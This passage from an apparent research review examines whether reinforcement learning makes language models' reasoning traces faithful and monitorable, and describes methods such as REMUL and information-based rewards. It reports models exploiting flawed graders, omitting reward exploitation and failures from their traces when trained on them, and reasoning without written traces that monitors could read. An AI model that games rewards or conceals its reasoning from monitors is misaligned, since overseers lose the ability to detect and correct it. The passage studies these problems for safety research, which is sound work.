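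However, replacing the trace with meaningless filler tokens hardly affected any of the models, and the untrained 7B model did slightly better. It had followed its trace without benefiting from it. A test that only removes the trace would therefore show that the models barely needed it before or after training, and would not detect the change that appears when the trace and the image conflict.

Training also made the traces much better. The untrained 7B model improved from 0.601 to 0.876 when it was given the trained model's traces. Those traces contained useful judgements about the images, but the trained model would have given nearly the same scores without them. A trace may therefore assess an image well without accurately describing how the model chose its score.

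Li and colleagues also added text to the training prompts that correlated with the human scores. The models learned to use it, even when it had no bearing on image quality. A model that learns to rate chapters could similarly rely on an author's name or a chapter's length and still write a plausible review. It is less certain that chapter planning works like image scoring, because the trace can contribute more to a 100-token plan than to a single number.

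### Why the studies disagree

These studies measured different things, and training can improve one while making another worse. For example, a model may mention hints more often, which raises monitorability, while its answers depend less on the trace.

Even two measures of how much a model's answer depends on its trace can conflict. Jia, Benton and Easley (2026), in *Faithfulness as Information Flow*, compared Qwen3-8B with a 14-billion-parameter model distilled from DeepSeek-R1. When a hint had changed the answer, judges found that Qwen's traces mentioned the hint 89.4% of the time and the other model's 54.3%. Qwen depended less on its trace by a measure of necessity, which was how much the answer's probabilities changed when the trace was hidden from it. But it depended more by a second measure, based on the answer's sensitivity to small changes in each token's internal representation.

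Jia and colleagues conclude that the first measure is unreliable, because they expected the model that verbalised more hints to depend more on its trace. But a model could depend heavily on its trace and still omit the hint, so the first measure may have measured dependence accurately.

The task affects faithfulness because it determines whether a model can reach the answer without its written reasoning. A model may need to write out the steps of a long calculation, but it can often judge a picture just by looking at it. Flawed rewards add a shortcut that the model can find without writing any reasoning.

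The results also depend on when in training the traces are assessed. Chen and colleagues and Xiong and colleagues both saw early gains that later levelled off or partly reversed. Researchers who stopped after a few hundred steps could conclude that reinforcement learning improves traces, while those who compared only the first and last versions of the same model could find no benefit.

The effect also depends on whether training scores the trace itself. *Predicting when RL training breaks chain of thought* notes that penalising problematic reasoning can teach a model to leave it out of the trace without changing its behaviour, although in other settings the trace stays readable. *Vincent Cheng's Shortform* (Cheng, 2026) quotes an example from Google's safety documentation for Gemini 4 Argon. In a small experimental run that trained on the trace, the share of reward exploitation that the trace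 did not mention rose from 11.2% to 36.4%. In a comparable run whose scoring excluded the trace, mentions of reward exploitation stayed roughly constant. Researchers who want better traces therefore need a training objective that does not penalise a model for disclosing problematic reasoning.

### Rewarding traces that other models can follow

*Balancing Faithfulness and Performance in Reasoning via Multi-Listener Soft Execution* (Sivakumaran, Yu and colleagues, 2026) proposes REMUL, a method based on the assumption that a trace is more likely to be faithful if other models can follow it to the same conclusion.

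The model in training, called the speaker, writes a trace and an answer. Software keeps the first 25%, 50% or 75% of the trace and gives each version to three other models, the listeners. They receive the question and continue the reasoning, but they don't see the speaker's answer. The reward counts how many of the nine resulting answers match it:

$$r_{\text{match}}=\sum_{i=1}^{3}\sum_{j=1}^{3}\mathbf{1}[a_{ij}=a]$$

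Here, a is the speaker's answer and a_ij is listener i's answer from version j of the trace. Suppose the speaker names Marta as the thief. If one listener agrees after the shortest version, two after the middle one, and all three after the longest, the reward is 6.

The reward does not depend on whether Marta is guilty. The researchers therefore tried adding 3 points for a correct answer, but rewarding correctness conflicted with rewarding agreement among listeners. With the bonus, a wrong answer that every listener reaches earns 9 points, the same as a right answer with six matches. REMUL instead trains the speaker with the listener reward alone, then trains a small set of added parameters to produce correct answers. The training signal in this second stage comes only from the answer, not the trace.

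The training questions covered tasks such as logical deduction, navigation and tracking shuffled objects. One test used 250 murder mysteries from the MuSR benchmark, so of these methods, this one was tested on the material closest to a narrative task. The table shows accuracy and the share of hint-driven answers in which the model verbalised the hint.

| Training | Qwen3-14B, accuracy | Qwen3-14B, hint verbalised | Phi-4, accuracy | Phi-4, hint verbalised |
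|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 65.8% | 76.4% | 72.3% | 65.1% |
| Correctness only | 65.4% | 72.8% | 73.9% | 62.0% |
| Listeners only | 60.5% | 80.1% | 67.0% | 68.2% |
| Both in one reward | 62.2% | 74.5% | 69.1% | 63.5% |
| REMUL | 65.8% | 79.5% | 71.6% | 67.7% |

Training on correctness alone made both models less likely to verbalise the hint. The listener reward made them more likely to verbalise it but lowered accuracy by about five points. Combining the two in one reward made both models worse on both measures than before training. REMUL kept most of the gain from the listener reward and lost little or no accuracy.

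The gains on the mysteries are small. Even if the hint had changed all 250 of Qwen's answers, an increase of 3.1 points would be only about eight cases, and the hint probably changed far fewer answers than that. The researchers detected mentions of the hint with a keyword search, which can also count passing mentions.

Agreement among listeners is not direct evidence of faithfulness either, because if a story makes the murderer obvious, the listeners will name the same person whatever the trace contains. But REMUL also improved results on tests that cut traces short or inserted errors into them, which suggests the speaker's own answers came to depend more on its traces.

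REMUL's traces were shorter and more direct, whereas *Monitoring Monitorability* reports that longer traces are typically more monitorable. Both can be true, because a longer trace can hold more information but may also include digressions that make it harder to continue. REMUL's main drawback is the extra computation during training, which requires nine additional continuations for every output, but the speaker runs alone afterwards.

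### Making information pass through the trace

Jia and colleagues leave the reward unchanged and alter how the model learns from it. When the model writes its answer, a mechanism called attention lets it use information from the trace or directly from the prompt. If all the relevant information passes through the trace, someone reading the trace is more likely to find it.

They want the trace to be sufficient, necessary and also complete, meaning that the prompt adds almost nothing once the trace is known. The researchers tried four ways of encouraging this during training:

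- **Update mask:** the answer cannot draw directly on the prompt while the model learns from an output.
- **Gradient mask:** the answer can draw on the prompt, but training does not strengthen that direct connection.
- **CoT gradient:** only the positions in the trace contribute directly to changes in the model's parameters.
- **FACT:** training disturbs the model's internal representation of the prompt, and the model has to learn to cope with this.

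The experiments used models with 1 to 12 billion parameters on arithmetic with hints, code repair and general mathematics. The methods made it easier to see in the traces when models used shortcuts, and they raised scores on the researchers' measures of faithfulness. In some settings, wrong hints also changed fewer answers.

The two masks would take a lot of computation and memory to use on novels. They don't work with a standard fast method of computing attention, and their extra memory use grows with the square of the text's length. A text of 1,000 tokens has a million pairs of positions, while one of 100,000 tokens has ten billion, and a model computes attention many times in each layer. The overhead of the other two methods grows only in proportion to the length.

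A trace of a few hundred tokens cannot contain everything in a novel that bears on a character, so the requirement of completeness is hard to meet. A model that relies on the trace for its information will also repeat the trace's mistakes. Models already tend to follow an outdated trace rather than the source, and training them to rely less on the prompt could make this worse.

### Rewarding a trace for being informative

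Anwar and colleagues begin with what a reader could learn from a trace. Let X be the prompt, Z the trace, O the output and Y some property of the output, such as whether a character description blames Marta. The conditional mutual information I(Y; Z | X) measures how much the trace reduces uncertainty about Y for someone who already has the prompt. They prove that the trace can improve the accuracy of the best possible monitor by at most

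$$\delta\le\sqrt{2\,I(Y;Z\mid X)}$$

For example, if the mutual information is 0.02, the improvement cannot exceed 20 percentage points. The formula gives only an upper limit, and a real monitor may misunderstand the trace and do much worse.

Developers often don't know in advance which property they will need to monitor. The researchers therefore reward traces that are informative about the output as a whole. GRPO already produces a group of n traces and outputs for each prompt, so they compare how probable each output is after its own trace with how probable it is on average after all the traces in the group:

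$$r_i=\frac{1}{m_i}\left[\log P(o_i\mid x,z_i)-\log\frac{1}{n}\sum_{k=1}^{n}P(o_i\mid x,z_k)\right]$$

Here m_i is the length of output i in tokens. Suppose a group has four traces and one output is the single token "Marta". If the token's probability is 0.9 after its own trace and 0.1 after each of the others, the average is 0.3 and the reward is log 3, or about 1.10. If the probability is 0.9 after all four traces, the reward is zero, however good the traces are, because knowing which one the model wrote does not help to predict the answer.

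In their first paper, Anwar and colleagues added this reward to training on tasks with flawed graders, where a monitor also supplied part of the reward. Coverage on the theorem task rose to 2.47, from 0.97 with the monitor alone, and legibility stayed near 4. Models also exploited the graders less often, but did not stop entirely.

Anwar, Bakker and colleagues (*Monitorability Is Trainable*, 2026) later turned the method into a separate stage after ordinary training. The new version focuses on the least informative traces and limits how much the output that follows a given trace can change. This limit discourages the model from giving ordinary words a private meaning and helps preserve its existing behaviour.

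In one experiment, the researchers first trained gpt-oss-120b to write shorter traces, which lowered its monitorability on GPQA, as rated by another language model, from 3.79 to 3.48 on a four-point scale. The new stage recovered 56.3% of this loss, or only about 0.18 points, while keeping 80.2% of the reduction in length. It recovered less of the loss on MMLU-Pro (42.4%) and competition mathematics (23.6%).

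A second experiment used a smaller model that earlier training had taught to leave failures out of its traces. The new stage raised the share of exploited tests that a monitor detected from 1.4% to 37.4%, while false alarms rose only from 2.9% to 3.9%. When training rewarded longer traces instead, detection rose only to 3.9%, so the improvement did not come from length.

The method needs no labels or additional models, but it requires calculating the probability of every output after every trace in its group, which means 256 calculations per prompt with 16 outputs. It can also lower accuracy. On GPQA, gpt-oss-120b reached 81.6% with the original reward, compared with 91.4% when it trained on the task reward. When prompts described the grading, accuracy was 90% or more, but the traces repeated the answer more often. Only about 1% of them contained an explicit attempt to exploit the reward.

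A trace can be informative without being faithful. If "Marta" appears in the trace as the answer, a reader can easily predict the output but can't tell that the user's suspicion influenced it. Anwar and colleagues report that their gains in monitorability correlate with improvements in faithfulness, but their reward is based on information about the output and does not require a full account of the computation.

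### When a model no longer needs to write

The argument that the reasoning a task requires must appear in the trace depends on how much a model can reason without one. In an issue brief, the Frontier Model Forum states that standard architectures cannot carry out long sequences of reasoning without a trace. But OpenAI's *What affects chain-of-thought monitorability across the model lifecycle?* (Pachocki and colleagues, 2026) reports that stronger models can do more reasoning without writing it down.

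Researchers therefore can't assume that a task that required written steps in 2025 still does. They have to compare each new model's performance with and without a trace. AISI's *How AI systems are becoming harder to monitor* (2026), based on tests of models before release, reports that several properties that make AI systems monitorable are weakening.

This makes training aimed at the trace more relevant, including for the narrative tasks that small models could already do with little or no trace. Such training can reward or enforce the use of a trace even when the model could do the task without one.

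### What researchers have tried on stories

Among these methods, only REMUL was tested on narratives, using murder mysteries that were not part of its training. No published experiment appears to apply any of the three approaches to whole novels, chapter plans or story writing. The reward for question-and-answer traces about characters also targeted the traces' content, but it measured agreement with a reference description instead of faithfulness.

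Anwar and colleagues' reward seems well suited to chapter planning. It would apply to the several hundred tokens before "In summary:", which the original reward did not check, and it would not need a reference chapter. The reward is zero when every trace leads to the same short answer, but it would rarely be zero here because the 16 plans in a group differ from one another.

But longer outputs can easily reach this reward's maximum. The average over the group includes the output's own trace, so the reward can never exceed log n divided by the output's length. For 16 plans of 100 tokens each, the maximum is 2.77 / 100, or about 0.028. If a plan's own trace makes each token's log-probability just 0.1 higher than the other traces do, the difference over the whole plan is 10 and the reward is already almost at its maximum. A trace could do this by supplying a few distinctive phrases, and one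 that settled every event in the chapter would get a reward almost no higher. Researchers who used this reward for plans would therefore still need to change events in the trace and check whether the plan changes to match.
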